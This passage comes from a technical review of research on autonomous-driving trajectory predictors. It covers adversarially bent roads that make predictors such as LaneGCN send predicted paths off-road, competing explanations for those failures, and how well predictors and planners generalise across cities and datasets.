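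They then used the part of LaneGCN that processes the map to turn each square into a list of 128 numbers. Squares with similar numbers should have similar roads. For each altered scene they used as a query, they retrieved the ten most similar squares and ran the predictor on them.

LaneGCN's predictions left the road in examples from all four places. Bahari and colleagues' supplement shows nine real locations, and LaneGCN's prediction stayed in the drivable area in the other five. One success is in the same part of Mexico City as one failure, and the supplement's links give the same map coordinates for both.

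The retrieval shows that the predictor can fail on real road shapes as well as artificial curves. Bahari and colleagues report examples but no off-road rate for the retrieved places, so the retrieval doesn't show how often the predictor fails on real roads. They describe the match between generated and real roads as partial. The comparison also uses LaneGCN's map features, so two roads may count as similar because LaneGCN represents them similarly.

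OpenStreetMap contains roads but no recordings of how vehicles moved on them, so the vehicle motion in these examples must come from somewhere else. The examples test predictions on real road shapes but not in real traffic, and there is no true future path to compare the predictions with.

### Training on bent roads

Bahari and colleagues then fine-tuned LaneGCN, training it for ten more passes on a mixture of the original data and altered scenes. They tested the original and fine-tuned models at several strengths of bend, which they call the transformation power. For a smooth turn, the power is $3000\,\alpha_2$, so the worked example has a power of 6.

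The table's second column shows how far a smooth turn would shift the road 27 metres ahead, with the other parameters as in the worked example. The other columns give hard off-road rates for all three shapes combined.

| Power | Shift of a smooth turn | LaneGCN | LaneGCN after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m | 8% | 7% |
| 3 | 4.6 m | 35% | 21% |
| 5 | 7.7 m | 49% | 30% |
| 7 | 10.7 m | 58% | 38% |
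| 9 | 13.8 m | 66% | 46% |

The low rate at power 1 is weak evidence that LaneGCN follows gentle bends. A shift of 1.5 metres is less than half a lane, so a straight prediction would usually end on the road anyway. At power 3, where a straight prediction would often miss the road, LaneGCN failed in about a third of scenes.

At full power, fine-tuning reduced the hard off-road rate from 66% to 46% and the soft rate from 23% to 14%. On the original scenes, the models with and without fine-tuning had the same average displacement error, 1.35 metres, and the same final displacement error, 2.98 metres. These standard measures therefore don't reveal that the model without fine-tuning predicts off-road trajectories more often when the road is bent.

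In one example, the original model based its prediction almost entirely on the target's past motion, and the predicted path left the road, while the fine-tuned model's prediction followed the bend. So the network can learn to use the map more when its training data require it. But even after training on bent roads, LaneGCN's predictions still left the road in nearly half of the scenes at full power.

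The improvement may also be specific to these roads. The fine-tuned model was trained and tested on the same three families of curves, so the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a hairpin bend or a roundabout. Bahari and colleagues also don't say whether they repeated the search against the fine-tuned model. If they reused roads chosen to make the original model fail, a new search would probably find a failure rate above 46%.

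### Results since 2022

The attack's code is public, in a library described on the project page *How robust are the trajectory prediction models*, and other researchers have since applied the attack to newer predictors. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hard off-road rate of HPTR, an attention-based predictor, rose from 1.5% to 66% on 100 scenes from the Argoverse 2 dataset. On the same dataset, Rahimi and Alahi found that bent roads raised a distance-based off-road score from 0.30 to 1.19 for Autobots, a small attention-based predictor, and from 0.68 to 4.16 for Wayformer.

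The problem therefore also affects predictors other than the three from 2020. But these numbers measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the predictors.

The rates for LaneGCN and HPTR are worst-case rates, while Rahimi and Alahi average over different types and degrees of bend. Neither kind of rate can be calculated from the other, and the two can rank predictors in opposite orders. Suppose the attack tries 60 roads in each scene on two hypothetical predictors. The first goes off-road in every scene, but only on the three sharpest roads, so its worst-case rate is 100% and its average rate is 5%. The second goes off-road on all 60 roads in a fifth of the scenes and on none in the rest, so both of its rates are 20%.

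Rahimi and Alahi also measure distance instead of counting failures. Their score penalises each predicted point that is outside the drivable area or within a small margin of its edge, and the penalty grows with distance. The score sums these penalties along each path and averages the sums over all six predicted paths. Ignoring the margin, Wayformer's score of 4.16 could come from one path in six with ten points that are each 2.5 metres off the road, or from six paths that each have 60 points 7 centimetres off. The hard off-road rate would be very different in the two cases.

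Even the two 66% figures are not equivalent. LaneGCN predicts three seconds ahead and HPTR six, which gives HPTR's path more time to leave the road. Abouelazm and colleagues also seem to count several paths per scene instead of one, because some of their rates, such as 1.5% and 29.5%, would be impossible if each of the 100 scenes counted only once.

The definition of "off-road" can hide the effect of bent roads entirely. In *Path Diffuser*, Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) used the attack to test models that generate traffic for simulations. These models receive a map and each vehicle's starting position, heading and speed, but no motion history. One version without a component for following lanes often generated straight paths on bent roads. Its vehicles ended an average of 1.90 metres from the lane centre, compared with 1.25 metres on the original maps. For recorded paths, the distance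 hardly changed, from 1.13 to 1.16 metres.

Yet this version's off-road rate fell slightly, from 5.67% to 5.52%. The rate counts a path as off-road only if it goes more than 4 metres from the centreline, so it misses smaller departures. A simpler baseline had the lowest off-road rate, 4.98% on bent roads, because it predicted that most vehicles would barely move.

The most recent results for the scene attack appear to be from 2025. In 2026, Navarro and colleagues instead tested predictors on unfamiliar layouts by holding back recorded scenes whose maps have an unusual structure. Their example is a straight, fast road with few crossings. A predictor could do well there by continuing the vehicle's past motion, so the benchmark does not replace testing whether predictors follow an unexpected bend.

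## Does reliance on traffic cause the off-road predictions?

The case for blaming traffic has four steps:

1. In the training data, the lane layout and the traffic nearly always agree.
2. The predictor learns to use surrounding vehicles as a proxy cue for the lane layout.
3. A new layout breaks the agreement.
4. The predictor follows the traffic instead of the lane, and its predicted path leaves the road.

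Vehicle tracks alone are enough to reconstruct lanes, which is good evidence that layout and traffic agree in training. *A Fast and Map-Free Model for Trajectory Prediction in Traffics* (Xiang, Zhang and Nan, 2023) also describes a predictor with no map that was more accurate on Argoverse than most leading map-based predictors of the time. Vehicle motion therefore carries much of the information that a map would add, at least as measured by displacement error. But the predictor receives both the target's history and its neighbours' motion, so its accuracy doesn't show how much of that information comes from the neighbours.

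Whether predictors use traffic as a proxy cue is less clear. Roelofs and colleagues found that deleting irrelevant vehicles changes predictions, and Lu and colleagues describe one scene in which a predictor gave little weight to the road border and a lot to an irrelevant vehicle. But Makansi and colleagues found that neighbours contributed almost nothing to predictions on nuScenes.

The claim that surrounding traffic stops matching the lanes in a new layout is the weakest of the four. Traffic in an unfamiliar city follows its lanes too. Even at a fork, neighbouring vehicles may leave the target vehicle's lane, but a predictor that copies them can still produce a path that stays on a road.

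### Traffic in the scene attack

The highest off-road rates come from the scene attack, which bends the surrounding vehicles' tracks along with the road, so the map and traffic still agree. If a car ahead has driven round the new bend, a prediction that copies its track will stay on the road.

The linear model from the earlier worked example makes this precise. Let $h$ now stand for the curvature of the target's own recent path, and give it a weight too:

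$$\hat{y} = w_m m + w_a a + w_h h$$

On a long bend that the target has already entered, the lane, the neighbours' paths and the target's history all have the same curvature, so the training error is zero whenever the weights add up to one. In the scene attack, the lane and the neighbours' paths curve but the target's history is straight. With a bend radius of 60 metres, the lane moves 7.5 metres sideways over the next 30 metres, while the prediction moves only $(w_m + w_a) \times 7.5$ metres. The error is therefore $w_h \times 7.5$ metres, and the weight on traffic does not add to it.

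A model with weights of 0.2 on the map and 0.8 on traffic makes no error in this test, while one with 0.2 on the map and 0.8 on history misses by 6 metres. If real predictors behaved like these models, high off-road rates in the scene attack would be evidence of reliance on history, not on traffic.

Traffic could contribute to the off-road predictions in real scenes. The tracks of vehicles beside or behind the target end before the bend begins, so the attack leaves them straight. A predictor that relies heavily on these vehicles could predict that the target will also continue straight. Many scenes may also have no car far enough ahead to show the bend. Bahari and colleagues do not report separate rates for scenes with and without such a car, which would help to determine whether traffic contributes.

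### Does the target's own history usually suffice?

Bahari and colleagues suspect that models predict off-road paths because they rely on the target's history. They saw that in most training samples, the history already contained enough information about the future path, which reduces the need to reason about the road. The attack removes this information, because the bend begins ahead of the vehicle and its past motion doesn't indicate the bend.

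They call this speculation and leave further study to future work. They don't report how many samples there are in which history suffices. They consider one objection, that LaneGCN's designers had already tested how much each component contributes. They answer that those tests measured accuracy, and that a predictor can gain accuracy from the map without learning that the road limits where the vehicle can go.

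Other results make the hypothesis plausible for short predictions. Chang and colleagues' straight-line baseline stayed on the drivable area in most Argoverse scenes. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* compares networks that plan the car's own path over three seconds. Extrapolating the car's current velocity gave a lower average displacement error than every network that did not receive the car's own motion as an explicit input. Some versions of Epona, which does receive the car's past positions, do better than extrapolation at intersections but worse in ordinary and night-time scenes, where extrapolation is enough.

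How often a vehicle's history is enough to predict its path depends on the dataset. Yao notes that, in building its dataset, Waymo deliberately favoured target vehicles that depart from constant velocity or a straight path. The map is therefore more useful to a predictor trained on these targets. This fits the results for Traj-Explainer, which was trained on Waymo data and whose Shapley values were highest for the map and lowest for history.

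A car's motion history may also matter more for speed than for steering, and missing a bend is a steering error. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested a camera-based planner on 120 clips of US driving on curved roads. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned motion along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. For sideways motion, the cameras had much more influence relative to history. If the same is true of trajectory predictors, a test that combines forward and sideways motion will overstate how much history determines whether a path stays on the road.

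### Taking the history away

If predictors neglect the map because the target's history is enough for prediction, removing that history should make them use the map. *Stay on Track* tested this with two modified versions of LaneGCN. One had the history hidden in half of its training samples, and the other never received it.

The table gives the off-road probability, which is the total probability that the predictor assigns to paths with at least one off-road point, averaged over scenes. The last row is a baseline that has no map and applies several fixed accelerations. Each bend was tested to the left and to the right, and the table shows the worse result.

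| Version | Original scenes | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| LaneGCN, history hidden in half of training | 0.7% | 45.7% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| LaneGCN, no history | 1.0% | 54.7% | 68.6% | 67.8% |
| Fixed accelerations, no map | 14.5% | 58.2% | 57.6% | 61.9% |

Hiding the history in half of the training samples slightly improved predictions on two road shapes and worsened them on the third. Removing it completely worsened them on all three. Removing the history also raised MultiPath++'s off-road probability on double turns from 67.1% to 73.8%. *Stay on Track* concludes that neither change makes the predictors more robust.

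This is evidence against the simplest version of the history hypothesis, but a predictor without history still has access to the vehicle's heading, because the usual coordinates place the target at the origin with its heading along one axis. If most vehicles in the training data continue roughly straight ahead, the network can learn to predict that motion from the coordinates alone and make little use of the map.

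The network without history also has no information about the vehicle's speed, so its predictions have to cover a wider range of speeds. On ordinary scenes, its predicted endpoints lay an average of 5.7 metres from their mean position, compared with 3.8 metres for the standard LaneGCN. Some of its paths are probably too long, and a longer path is more likely to leave the road at a bend. Part of the increase in off-road probability may therefore come from the missing speed information.

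The result also counts against traffic as the main cause. The version without history apparently still received the motion of the surrounding vehicles, which the attack had bent to match the road. If it had learned to use neighbouring vehicles in place of the lane, its predictions should have followed the bend whenever there was a car ahead. Instead, it assigned more than half of its probability to off-road paths.

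On double turns, LaneGCN does worse than the baseline with no map, and on ripple roads it does only slightly better. On single turns, its off-road probability is 20 points lower than the baseline's, so it gets some information about the bend from the map or from the bent traffic.

### Three other explanations

A predictor might use its map properly on ordinary roads but misread road shapes it has never seen. *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) trained predictors in one city and tested them in another with more unusual road geometry. In one example, two of the predictors, MTP and MultiPath, continued the vehicle's past motion and missed a curve in the road. They may have relied on past motion only because they couldn't interpret the map.

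The training data may also contain too few curves. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted the trajectories in a large part of the Waymo dataset by type. More than 80% were straight or fit none of the defined types, so clear turns made up less than a fifth.

LaneGCN's predictions left the road less often after fine-tuning on bent roads, which would be expected if its original training data had lacked curves. But the altered scenes also added new map shapes and vehicles whose past motion did not indicate the upcoming bend, so the improvement is equally good evidence that either of those had been missing.

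Finally, standard training only reduces the distance to the recorded path and does not penalise leaving the road. But DATF, whose training includes a term that encourages on-road predictions, did worst in the scene attack. This may be because the term has little effect when almost all training predictions are already on the road. DATF also differs from the other predictors in many ways, so its result doesn't show that an off-road penalty is useless.

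A missing penalty would explain why training fails to correct off-road paths, but not which input leads a path off the road. It could also combine with any of the other causes. For example, a predictor might continue the target's past motion by default, misread a sharp bend on the map, and be trained without any extra penalty for predicting a path onto the pavement rather than into the next lane.

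### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out how much the surrounding traffic contributes to off-road predictions, researchers could alter the road and the neighbours independently. Starting with recorded scenes that have a straight road and at least one car ahead of the target, they would keep the road straight or bend it, and keep the neighbours' tracks straight, bend them or remove them. They would keep the target's history straight and measure the off-road rate in all six combinations.

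| Road | Neighbours | If traffic is a proxy cue | If history usually suffices | If map shapes are unfamiliar or curves too rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | Low | Low | Low |
| Straight | Bent | High | Low | Low |
| Straight | Removed | Low, or somewhat higher | Low | Low |
| Bent | Straight | High | High | High |
| Bent | Bent | Low | High | High |
| Bent | Removed | High, unless the predictor turns to the map | High | High |

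The scene attack covers only the condition in which the road and the neighbours' paths both bend. The high off-road rate there fits the last two columns but not the one for traffic. However, a predictor may use several cues, and the attack can't reveal a moderate reliance on traffic alongside a strong reliance on history. In the linear model, reliance on traffic would appear most clearly when the road is straight and the neighbours' paths bend, where the sideways error is $w_a \times 7.5$ metres.

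The lack of an off-road penalty implies no particular pattern across the six conditions, because the predicted path would leave the road wherever the predictor's main cue led it off. To test this explanation, researchers would have to retrain the predictor with a penalty and repeat all six measurements. If the missing penalty is the main problem, the high off-road rates should fall, whichever cue causes them.

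No published study appears to report off-road rates for these six conditions, or to bend the road and the neighbours separately.

The experiment is hard to interpret because the neighbours drive over the kerb, either by going straight where the road bends or by curving away from a straight road. Drivers almost never do this, so a higher off-road rate could be the network's response to unfamiliar input rather than a sign that it relies on traffic. Bending the neighbours' paths to the left in half of the scenes and to the right in the other half would help, because a predictor that copies the neighbours should shift its predicted path in the direction they bend. Unfamiliar input alone would not produce such a consistent shift. Recorded scenes at forks would avoid the problem, because neighbours there can leave the target's lane and stay on a road.

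The six conditions also can't distinguish reliance on history from trouble with the map, because both would produce the same off-road rates. To tell them apart, researchers could copy common bends from the training maps and place them just ahead of vehicles that have been driving straight. A predictor that relies on history would still leave the road, while one that has trouble only with unfamiliar shapes would follow the bends.

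Retraining with more recorded curves on which the target had already begun to turn could then test whether curves are too rare in the training data. If they are, the off-road rate on bent roads should fall. The added curves should help little if the problem is instead that the target's past motion is usually enough to predict its path, because it is enough in these examples too.

### Removing all the traffic

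The closest published result comes from removing neighbouring vehicles without changing the road. Jeon and colleagues trained two kinds of driving policy, networks that control a car step by step in a simulator. One kind learned by imitating recorded drivers and the other by trial and error. The researchers then removed random shares of the other vehicles from 10,000 Waymo scenes.

When the car was alone, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. An empty road should be easier to drive, so Jeon and colleagues conclude that the policies rely partly on a spurious link to the presence of other vehicles. The effect shrank as training data increased.

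This result supports a link between traffic and staying on the road, which the deletion tests on predictors did not measure. It doesn't show that the policies used traffic to find the lane. The training data contained few single-vehicle scenes, so an empty road was a distribution shift, and Jeon and colleagues suspect this is part of the cause. Errors can also build up in a simulator, because each steering mistake changes the policy's next input. A predictor that outputs a whole path at once doesn't have this problem.

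To understand the drop in performance, the researchers looked at the 100 scenes with the largest difference between driving alone and driving in traffic. In the scene they illustrate, the car crashed in both cases. After the crash in traffic, its internal plan still pointed towards the goal and it returned to its route, but when it was alone, the plan collapsed. This suggests a general disruption more than the loss of a guide to the lane, though it is only one scene.

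Jeon and colleagues also changed the networks' internal forecasts for nearby vehicles and checked whether the car's plan changed in response. It did in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error policy and 40 of 64 for SMART, a trajectory predictor, so traffic causally affects the planned path. Most of these cases tested whether the car would avoid a collision, which is a proper use of traffic. In one case, correcting a badly wrong forecast for the vehicle in front also moved the car's plan out of an off-road area two seconds ahead.

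### Altering the map and leaving the traffic alone

Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, altered the map but kept every vehicle's recorded motion. They tested four predictors on nuScenes with small map changes optimised to make the predictions as inaccurate as possible. Averaged over the kinds of change they tried, the errors rose by between 29% (LaPred's average displacement error) and 110% (PGP's final displacement error).

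So these predictors respond to the map, even when traffic and history still point to the original path. In one scene, Trajectron++ correctly predicted a left turn on the original map, but predicted a turn in the wrong direction after the map was altered. If the predictors had inferred the layout almost entirely from traffic or history, one might expect changes to the map to have little effect.

But a large response to an optimised change doesn't show that a predictor normally depends on the map. The optimisation can combine many tiny effects that would cancel out in an ordinary map, so an input with little influence can still produce a large error. In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all of the sensitivity of two predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, was to the most recent positions and velocities, yet an undetectable change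 to the map image could still raise the error of both sharply.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether cleaning up the altered map would restore the predictions. They filtered the image maps to remove small specks and smoothed the lanes in the maps made of points. These are the final errors in metres, for the best of ten paths, on a sample of ten recordings:

| Predictor | Map format | Original map | Altered map | Altered map after cleaning |
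|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Image | 2.64 | 5.02 | 2.75 |
| AgentFormer | Image | 5.13 | 9.31 | 5.27 |
| PGP | Lane points | 1.23 | 3.05 | 2.36 |
| LaPred | Lane points | 2.04 | 3.93 | 3.28 |

The top two rows may be swapped, since Trajectron++ had the larger error on the full validation set. Either way, filtering undid at least 95% of the increase for the predictors that use image maps. The shape of the road must therefore still have been visible in the altered images, and the errors came from fine patterns unrelated to where the road goes. For the predictors that use lane points, smoothing undid only a little over a third of the increase, so some of the effect may come from real changes in the lanes' shape.

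The study also measured displacement error, not off-road predictions. The recorded path stays the same when the map changes, so a predictor that followed an altered lane would score worse. An error of several metres could come from a wrong speed, a wrong turn onto another street or a path across the pavement. Off-road rates against both the original and the altered map would show whether the predictors had followed the altered lanes or left the road on both maps.

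## Do predictors fail on real roads they were not trained on?

Nobody has driven the bent roads of the scene attack, so there is no true path to compare a prediction with. Recordings from another city or dataset do contain true paths, but sensors, labelling, driving customs and traffic density may differ along with the lane layout. In the INTERACTION dataset, predictors missed far more often at sites they had not trained on, but even there the traffic changed along with the roads.

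Cross-city and cross-dataset tests of predictors mostly report displacement error, sometimes with miss rates or collisions. They rarely report off-road rates. For example, *DeepUrban* (2026) scores predictions at four drone-recorded locations by displacement error and collisions. The off-road rates come from tests of planners, which choose the self-driving car's own path.

### Between Argoverse 2 and Waymo

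Argoverse 2 gives predictors five seconds of history and Waymo only about one. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024) used five seconds of history for both datasets and scored predictions over the next 4.1 seconds, the most that Waymo's recordings allow. They kept only lane centrelines and pedestrian crossings from the maps, because Waymo lacks lane boundaries inside junctions. They trained on about 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes and tested on 42,465 Waymo scenes. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained on 472,235 Waymo scenes and tested on Argoverse 2.

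Both studies compare three designs. QCNet has 7.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and Forecast-MAE has 1.9 million. Both represent lanes and paths as lists of points. The researchers' predictor, EP, has about 0.35 million parameters and represents lanes, past motion and future paths as polynomials, which are smooth curves described by a few numbers. A polynomial can't reproduce every wobble in a recorded track, so EP is less able to learn the quirks of one dataset. The EP-Q version learns to predict several paths for every road user in the scene, as QCNet does. The EP-F version focuses on the target, as Forecast-MAE does.

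The table gives the final error, in metres, for the best of six predicted paths. The values in the last column are the 2025 study's Waymo results plus the increases it reports.

| Predictor | Tested on Waymo, trained on Waymo | Tested on Waymo, trained on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Argoverse 2, trained on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Argoverse 2, trained on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
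| Forecast-MAE | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.79 | 1.37 |
| EP-F | 0.83 | 1.38 | 0.87 | 1.33 |
| EP-Q | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 1.20 |

Training a predictor on one dataset and testing it on the other raises its error by 30 to 85%. EP-Q's error rises least in both directions, but QCNet starts from a lower error and remains more accurate on Waymo. When the researchers shrank QCNet and Forecast-MAE to roughly EP's size and trained them on Argoverse 2, EP still generalized better to Waymo, so its advantage seems to come partly from the polynomials and not just from its small size. The ranking also depends on the measure. For a single path, EP-Q has a higher average error than QCNet on Argoverse 2 (1.16 metres against 0.90) but a lower one on Waymo (1.14 against 1.32). Yao cites such reversals as a reason to test predictors on datasets they were not trained on.

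The 2025 study found that transfer worked much worse from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than the other way, even though Waymo has the larger training set. When EP-Q was trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo, its average single-path error fell slightly, from 1.16 to 1.14 metres. When it was trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, the error rose from 0.82 to 1.46 metres.

These figures compare one trained model on two different tests, so they also reflect how hard each test is. Training on the other dataset instead of the test's own raises EP-Q's error by similar amounts on both tests, 0.32 metres on Waymo (1.14 against 0.82) and 0.30 metres on Argoverse 2 (1.46 against 1.16). Most of the difference between directions, at least for EP-Q, is therefore because the Argoverse 2 test is harder. The comparison is not exact, because the Argoverse 2 versions were trained to predict six seconds ahead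 and the Waymo versions only 4.1.

Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons why Argoverse 2 is harder. Its recordings are noisier, and the conversion may have made the Waymo task too easy. Waymo favours targets that depart from steady motion, but with five seconds of history instead of one, part of the manoeuvre may already be over when the prediction starts. A predictor can then learn to continue the motion in the history. Some of their results support this second reason, but they consider the question open.

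Neither study measured how often predictions left the road or isolated the effect of lane layout. The datasets also differ in sensors, noise, selection of targets and how their maps divide lanes. Waymo's lane segments are longer, so a predictor would receive different map input for the same street in the two datasets.

The choice of training examples also made a large difference on identical roads. QCNet's single-path final error on Waymo was 4.32 metres when it trained only on the one scored road user per scene, and 3.37 metres when it trained on all road users. Mirroring every scene, which adds new road shapes, slightly increased EP-F's average error on Waymo, from 1.32 to 1.35 metres. But mirroring also puts traffic on the left side of the road, which happens in neither dataset.

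### Falling back on a straight line

*Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger drops in performance between Waymo and Argoverse. To reduce them, the paper combines a learned predictor, MTR, with a rule that the vehicle will keep its current velocity. A second network, the routing function, scores both predictions and outputs the one with the better score. It is trained alongside MTR, so its training data includes many of MTR's poor early predictions to compare with the recorded path.

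These are the average errors in metres, for the best of six paths where a predictor outputs several:

| Test data | MTR, trained on the same dataset | MTR, trained on the other | Constant velocity | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 0.41 | 6.85 | 3.27 | 3.05 |
| Waymo | 0.75 | 5.03 | 6.57 | 4.41 |

On Argoverse, the Waymo-trained MTR did far worse than a straight-line prediction, even though MTR was allowed six predictions instead of one. The ensemble beat both. Its advantage over MTR grew from 4% for predictions a tenth of a second ahead to 57% at eight seconds. When all the test scenes came from the training dataset, the ensemble was slightly worse than MTR.

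A change of road layout is unlikely to multiply MTR's error by 17. The predictors in the two Yao studies lost far less accuracy between Waymo and Argoverse 2 once the researchers gave both datasets the same history length and map contents. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also finds that MTR transfers fairly well to unfamiliar datasets, while the ensemble does poorly because its routing function does not reliably select the right prediction. A mismatch in how the data was fed to MTR seems a more likely cause of the 6.85-metre error.

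Li and colleagues did not measure off-road predictions either, and the ensemble could make them more common. Choosing the constant-velocity rule may lower the average error, but the rule does not use a map, so at a bend it predicts a path straight over the kerb.

### Miami and Pittsburgh

In *STraj*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on Argoverse 1 data from Miami or Pittsburgh and tested them on data from the other city. Both cities are in the same dataset, so the sensors and labelling stay the same. The table gives the error, in metres, at the end of a single three-second predicted path.

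| Predictor | Test city | Trained in the same city | Trained in the other city | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | Pittsburgh | 3.40 | 5.46 | 61% |
| LaneGCN | Miami | 3.84 | 7.24 | 89% |
| HPNet | Pittsburgh | 3.30 | 5.21 | 58% |
| HPNet | Miami | 3.41 | 5.82 | 71% |

So large errors can occur even when the sensors and labels stay the same. But these predictors had unusually narrow training data, from only one city, while the Argoverse 2 and Waymo recordings cover six cities each.

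Miami's scenes contain more lane segments and more road users than Pittsburgh's, and both counts are spread more evenly. Zhang and colleagues think this is why predictors trained in Miami transfer better. The explanation is plausible, but Miami has more of both, so the comparison can't show whether lanes or traffic matter. Local driving habits may also differ. The study reports displacement errors and miss rates, not off-road predictions.

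STraj adapts a predictor to a new city using recordings without known future paths. The predictor first trains on its original city with some lanes and vehicles hidden. It then predicts paths in the new city and trains on its own predictions, using only those that stay similar from one pass through the data to the next. This lowered LaneGCN's final error from 5.46 to 4.45 metres in Pittsburgh, but only from 7.24 to 6.90 metres in Miami, where its average error got worse.

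### Planners in new cities

Researchers usually score planners in a simulator, where small errors can build up, as in Jeon and colleagues' tests of driving policies. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about predictors.

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners built for nuPlan, a dataset from three US cities and Singapore. Its 1,182 test scenarios come from drone recordings, 180 of them from San Francisco and the rest from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen and Berlin. The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress and comfort, but a serious violation makes it zero. Progress is the distance covered relative to the human driver. The first three number columns are for recorded traffic that doesn't react to the planner's car.

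| Planner | Score on nuPlan | Score in new cities | Progress | Stayed on drivable area, recorded traffic | Stayed on drivable area, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36% | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49% | 97.6% | 89.8% |
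| CaRL (trial and error) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The scores fell sharply, mostly because the planners made too little progress or hit something. With one exception, they left the drivable area in fewer than 4% of scenarios.

These low rates are weaker evidence than they look. Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several of nuPlan's limits, because under the standard ones even the recorded human drives scored about 65 instead of 90. A car now fails only if it goes 3 metres beyond the drivable area, instead of 0.3 metres, so it can be entirely on the pavement and still pass. A car that barely moves is also unlikely to leave the road. When the other vehicles reacted to Diffusion Planner, its progress rose from 49% to 74% and its off-road rate from 2.4% to 10.2%. CaRL made even more progress but almost never left the road.

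San Francisco helps explain the lower scores. Its streets were as new to the planners as Munich's, and its recordings went through the same conversion. With reactive traffic, four of the five planners scored only 4 to 8 points lower there than on nuPlan, compared with 23 to 42 points lower across all five cities. New streets and drone data alone therefore seem to lower those four planners' scores fairly little, although the relaxed limits inflate the San Francisco scores. The German sites add many more pedestrians and cyclists, different driving customs and unfamiliar kinds of layout, such as pedestrian areas and car parks. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating these factors to future work.

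Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found much higher off-road rates in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. They trained a driving policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 nuPlan scenarios from Boston, then let it control all the moving vehicles in scenarios from Singapore. It failed to reach its goal in 57.7% of cases, and in 36.0% it failed after leaving the road. When they trained on Singapore and tested on Boston, the figures were 63.3% and 26.9%. The true off-road rates may be higher, since a car that left the road but still reached its goal counted as a success.

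These cities differ in more than layout, because people in Singapore drive on the left. In one example from Boston, a car using a policy trained in Singapore drifted into the oncoming lane and crashed head-on, and two cars later left the road. The policy also failed often without a change of city. A version trained on Singapore recordings failed in 44.5% of the Singapore scenarios, so the change of city accounts for only about 13 of the 57.7 percentage points.

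Poh and colleagues come closest to changing only the location, since their two training splits use the same four cities and the same sensors. Road departures account for 41%, 64% and 85% of the points that the three sensor-based planners lost on the geographically separate split. In a second experiment, they removed Pittsburgh from the original training data. The two sensor-based planners in this test scored about 11 points lower in Pittsburgh and less than one point lower elsewhere. A baseline that receives only the car's own motion lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, and this loss can't come from failing to recognise the streets because the baseline has no input about them. The remaining drop of roughly 7 points for the sensor-based planners depends on their sensor input.

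However, these planners have to find the road in sensor data, a difficulty that a predictor with an accurate map doesn't have.

### How much of the loss comes from the layout?

One way to estimate how much of the lost accuracy is due to lane layout is to correct for road shape and measure how much accuracy returns. Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes two such corrections. One, by Ye, Zhou and Wang, describes positions relative to the lane, which makes the predictor's inputs for a bend and a straight road more similar. The other trains on scenes altered with Bahari and colleagues' method. The table shows how much of the extra final error from training in a different city than the test city each method removes, calculated from the single-path results.

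| Method | LaneGCN, Pittsburgh | LaneGCN, Miami | HPNet, Pittsburgh | HPNet, Miami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-based positions | 30% | 2% | 54% | 22% |
| Altered roads in training | 23% | 6% | 69% | 16% |
| STraj | 49% | 10% | 78% | 39% |

The first two rows range from almost nothing to more than two thirds, so they don't support a single figure for the share of the loss caused by the layout. A correction may also miss some effects of the layout, or help for reasons unrelated to it. Correcting for road shape recovered a substantial part of the loss in some cases, but never all of it.

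The second half of Wang and colleagues' experiment provides the best evidence on off-road failures. They let the Boston policy practise by trial and error on Singapore's map, with a penalty for leaving the road and no recordings of how people drive there. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%. A version that practised in Boston with the same penalty improved much less when it moved to Singapore. The penalty and extra practice therefore don't explain the whole gain, so the local map must have contributed. The map shows the shape of the roads and the side on which to drive, but not local habits. Layout and driving side therefore probably account for most of the off-road failures that the policy avoided after adapting.

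The experiment also suggests that a policy can learn to follow new roads when there is little traffic to copy. The typical practice scene held four vehicles, and a vehicle was typically 124 metres from its nearest neighbour. Traffic could still have been a cause of the original failures. According to the densities Wang and colleagues fitted, Boston's scenes average nearly twice as many vehicles per kilometre of lane as Singapore's, so the policy may have lacked cues it was used to.

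No one has measured how many of a predictor's off-road errors in a new city are due to the lane layout. The cross-city displacement errors are large enough to put many predicted paths over the kerb, but they don't measure how many did go over it. Argoverse 1 marks the drivable area in both Miami and Pittsburgh, so researchers could calculate off-road rates for Zhang and colleagues' predictors without collecting new data. Comparing scenes with similar traffic density and speed would then remove two of the other differences between the cities.

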